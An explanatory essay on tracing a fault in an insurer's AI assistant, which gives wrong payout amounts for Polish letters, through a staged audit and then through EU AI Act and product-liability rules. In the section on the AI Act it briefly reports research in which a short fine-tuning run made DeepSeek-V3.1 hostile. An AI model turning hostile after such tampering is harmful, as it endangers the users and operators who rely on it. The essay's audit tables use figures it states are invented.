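Training records are much less useful without the means to retrain the model. A bill of materials can list the datasets, and estimates of each training stage's effect, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, can help auditors decide where to look, but neither can replace a new training run on corrected data.

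Some outside evaluators now have far better access than a customer's auditor. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These agreements are between a developer and its evaluators, so they don't give the insurer's auditor any right to see how a base model learned Polish.

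### The insurer's assistant, step by step

Suppose the insurer's auditor obtains all four levels of access. She collects 400 Polish letters from customers who have the add-on and translates them into English. The assistant gives the wrong amount for 8 of the English translations (2%) and 128 of the Polish originals (32%). Chance cannot explain a difference that large, and the policies determine the correct amounts.

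She then works from the cheapest test to the most expensive. The figures are invented, and those for retrained models are averages over three training runs:

| Step | What the auditor runs | Wrong amounts in 400 Polish letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant as customers use it | 128 (32%) |
| 2 | The contractor's weights on her own machine, at full precision | 124 (31%) |
| 3 | The same, with a missing sentence about add-ons restored to the Polish prompt | 80 (20%) |
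| 4 | The same, with the complete policy supplied by hand | 79 (20%) |
| 5 | The base model alone, asked only for the amount | 20 (5%) |
| 6 | The same base model, fine-tuned on corrected letters | 12 (3%) |
| 7 | A different base model, fine-tuned on the original letters | 16 (4%) |
| 8 | The different base model, fine-tuned on corrected letters | 8 (2%) |

Step 2 shows that the failure occurs without the hosting company, but it doesn't prove that hosting has no effect. If the two runs disagree on a tenth of the letters, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so hosting could account for up to about 4 points.

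The first fault, found in step 3, is that the employee who translated the prompt dropped a sentence. Restoring it lowers the error rate by 11 points. Supplying the complete policy by hand then makes almost no difference, so the retrieval library and the text length limit do not cause the remaining errors.

The contractor's new training runs show that the error arises mainly from the combination of the purchased letters and the base model. Correcting the letters almost eliminates it, and so does keeping the original letters and changing the base model. The auditor therefore can't blame the letters alone just because the base model usually gets the amount right.

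The order of the steps affects the comparison as well as the cost. If the auditor had left the prompt uncorrected, its errors would have appeared in every retrained version and made the versions harder to compare. As a last check, she puts the faulty prompt back and runs it with the model from step 6. The error rate rises from 3% to 14%, so omitting the sentence causes errors with the corrected model too.

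She therefore reports two faults. The insurer can repair the prompt in minutes. The contractor is best placed to repair the model, because it can fine-tune again on corrected letters, while the base model's developer might have to repeat part of pretraining. The insurer must pay its customers the missing money whatever the contractor does, because the customers' policies promise £8,000.

Repairing one component can also expose a weakness elsewhere, so the insurer should test the whole assistant again before using the new model. It could follow the process that Jiang and colleagues describe at Keeta. There, a new model must score at least as well as the current one in simulated conversations and in an inspection of the transcripts. It must then hold up in a live comparison with the current model, and a person must approve the release.

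If the contractor refuses to retrain, the audit ends at step 5. The auditor can still report the prompt fault, but for the other 20%, she can say only that the error appeared during fine-tuning.

### Five possible findings

An audit reports each fault as a separate finding and names the party to which that finding applies. The mistranslated prompt is the insurer's own fault, but a bank that licensed the finished assistant would have inherited it.

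| Finding | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Own | The failure continues when the auditor replaces the suspect dependencies with sound versions, and stops when she corrects the party's own part. That part departs from what it should do. |
| Inherited | The failure occurs without the party's own code or data, and stops when she replaces the dependency. The dependency departs from its documentation or from another requirement that its maker accepted. |
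| Interaction | She has results for both parts as they are, for each one replaced alone, and for both replaced. Neither part produces much of the failure without the other. |
| Environment | The same components, versions and inputs fail under one set of hardware, drivers or settings and work under another. |
| Undetermined | The failure is real, but the tests she could run leave more than one explanation standing. |

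Auditors often can't classify a fault as inherited because the component had no requirement to violate. If replacing the base model corrects an error in Polish, but the model's developer never promised good performance in Polish, the auditor should report only that the replacement corrected the error. Calling the fault "inherited" would suggest that the developer broke a promise.

An environment finding overlaps with the others because somebody chose the settings. If the hosting company's low numerical precision had caused the wrong amounts, the finding would be "environment", and the auditor would also record that the hosting company controls the setting. The insurer could then ask for higher precision or move to another host without changing the model.

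An auditor can reasonably conclude that the source of a fault is "undetermined" if she lists what she ruled out and which test would decide between the remaining explanations. For the insurer, she might report that the hosting effect is below about 4 points, that retrieval is ruled out, and that one fine-tuning run on corrected letters is still needed. The insurer then knows what to demand from the contractor. Guessing the most likely cause would be worse, because the insurer might pay to replace the base model and find that the new one has the same trouble with the same letters.

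### The EU's AI Act

European law assigns duties mainly by role, so a party can have duties without having caused the fault. Suppose the insurer in the example also offers the assistant to customers in Ireland, where EU law applies.

The AI Act calls a company a provider if it develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to give firms that build on the model documentation that lets them understand its capabilities and limitations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, and the type, origin and selection of its training data. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the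 market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

Such documentation could warn the insurer that the base model is weak in Polish, but it would seldom be detailed enough to explain a particular wrong answer. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this duty, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. A model with downloadable weights doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

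The European Commission's *Article 25* goes further, but only for high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, but probably not an assistant that explains cover for water damage. If a second insurer bought the assistant and adapted it to set life insurance premiums, that insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the first insurer would have to cooperate. Since amendments in July 2026, that cooperation expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

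This is close to what an auditor needs, but the first insurer can avoid it by stating clearly that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under draft guidance from May 2026, a system marketed for broad use without such an exclusion counts as high-risk itself. Many suppliers will probably add the exclusion for both reasons.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Volunteers who publish a free retrieval library are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open source. The article gives no procedure for making such an agreement with everyone who downloads a model. These requirements do not apply yet, because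 the same legislation that amended the article postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

The contractor's position depends on whether fine-tuning makes it the provider of a new model. The Act doesn't specify when that happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that it requires a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

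Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. When a contractor trains all the weights of the same model, its share of the original computation therefore depends only on the two amounts of data. Suppose the base developer trained on 15 trillion tokens and the contractor trains on letters that total 150 million tokens over several passes. The contractor then uses about 0.001% of the original computation. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to use a third.

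The European Commission (2025) accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion. If the contractor can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold instead, normally a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations. Even a contractor that met the criterion would have to document only its own changes. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

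The Commission designed this test to decide who must document a model, but it would be a poor test of who caused an error. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, a fine-tuning run of 40 steps was enough to make DeepSeek-V3.1 hostile. In the insurer's case, the contractor very probably has no duty under either article to record which letters it used, so the insurer has to secure that record by contract.

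### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the product liability rules of 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so courts have not yet had to apply it. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the old rules cover only products marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

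The directive would not help the customers who received £5,000 instead of £8,000, because it provides compensation only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Those customers can rely on their insurance policies instead.

Suppose, though, that a customer with a flooded kitchen asks the assistant in Polish what to do. The reply leaves out the warning to switch off the electricity, and she is injured. If a court treats the assistant as a product, the insurer is its manufacturer, because it had the assistant developed and offers it under its own name. The court must then decide whether the assistant provided the safety that a person is entitled to expect. It has to consider the needs of the assistant's intended users, who would include Polish speakers if the insurer invited letters in Polish.

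The insurer is liable for harm from a defective component that it chose to integrate. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective, and the customer can claim the full amount from either. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, so the insurer would have to pay for harm caused by a defect in their retrieval library.

The customer normally has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. The directive eases this in several situations:

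| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the court has ordered it | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

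The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They concern the product as a whole, so the customer doesn't have to show whether the prompt, the letters or the base model was responsible. She could win even if the best possible audit ended in "undetermined".

Fault attribution matters again when the companies divide the cost. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or the product maker's instructions. An audit like the insurer's could provide that proof for a base developer if the only fault were the sentence missing from the prompt.

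Another defence is hard to apply to learned weights. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product counts as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. A garage that fits new brakes can show that it did not touch the steering, but a contractor that has fine-tuned all of a model's weights may have no untouched part. If the contractor trained only an adapter, the base weights are unchanged, but every answer depends on both the adapter and the base weights. A court would have to decide what counts as a part of a model.

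The directive also excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence would rarely protect the insurer, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect. A few hundred Polish letters would have been enough to reveal it, even though tracing it to a source took new training runs.

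### Should integrators answer for what they include?

The directive makes the company that assembles a product liable to the injured person for everything inside it. This is reasonable because the insurer chose the contractor, the host and the library, and it alone knew that customers with the add-on would write in Polish. It can also test the assistant in the setting where people use it, which the base developer cannot do for thousands of different products. The customers have a contract with the insurer and have probably never heard of the contractor. If the insurer could avoid liability by blaming a supplier, it would also have less reason to look for faults in what it buys.

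Cobbe and colleagues, however, point out that customers of AI services rely on other companies to produce much of the technology, and often to run it. Customers may first learn of a problem through unexpected behaviour, and then struggle to find out where it arose or what they can do. Small customers usually have to accept standard contracts, and because a large provider depends very little on any one of them, they cannot easily demand training records or a pinned version. Checking each component may not help either, because assurances about individual components may not hold for the whole system.

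Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, concludes from their paper that often no single party can fairly be held to account. It notes that the involvement of so many parties has already led to proposals for strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, and for enterprise liability, which treats the contributing businesses as a unit. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) makes the related complaint that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the AI Act's fixed list of roles.

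The strength of the objection that integrators can't inspect a model depends on the fault. The objection is weak for the Polish letters, because the insurer could discover that the assistant failed one in three without understanding the model's weights. It is strong for a fault that appears only under a rare trigger, or for a change that a supplier makes after the insurer has finished testing, because inspection would matter there. In those cases the insurer may have done everything a careful buyer could do.

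EU data protection law offers a possible compromise. Cobbe and colleagues describe rulings in which the Court of Justice held several companies responsible for one chain of data processing, each for the stages it actually influenced. If the same approach applied to the assistant, the insurer would be responsible for its prompt and its choice of suppliers, and the contractor for its training. But an injured customer would first have to find out which company had influenced which stage, and the auditor needed eight steps and the cooperation of three companies to do that.

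It therefore seems better for the insurer to answer to the customer and recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. The directive allows this but leaves the terms to national law, so the insurer cannot count on the presumptions that help the customer and may have to prove which component was defective. If the contractor is a small company and the insurer has waived its claims in their contract, the insurer cannot recover from the contractor. The insurer can best negotiate for a pinned model, the fine-tuning data and a retraining run before it signs, while the contractor still wants the business.
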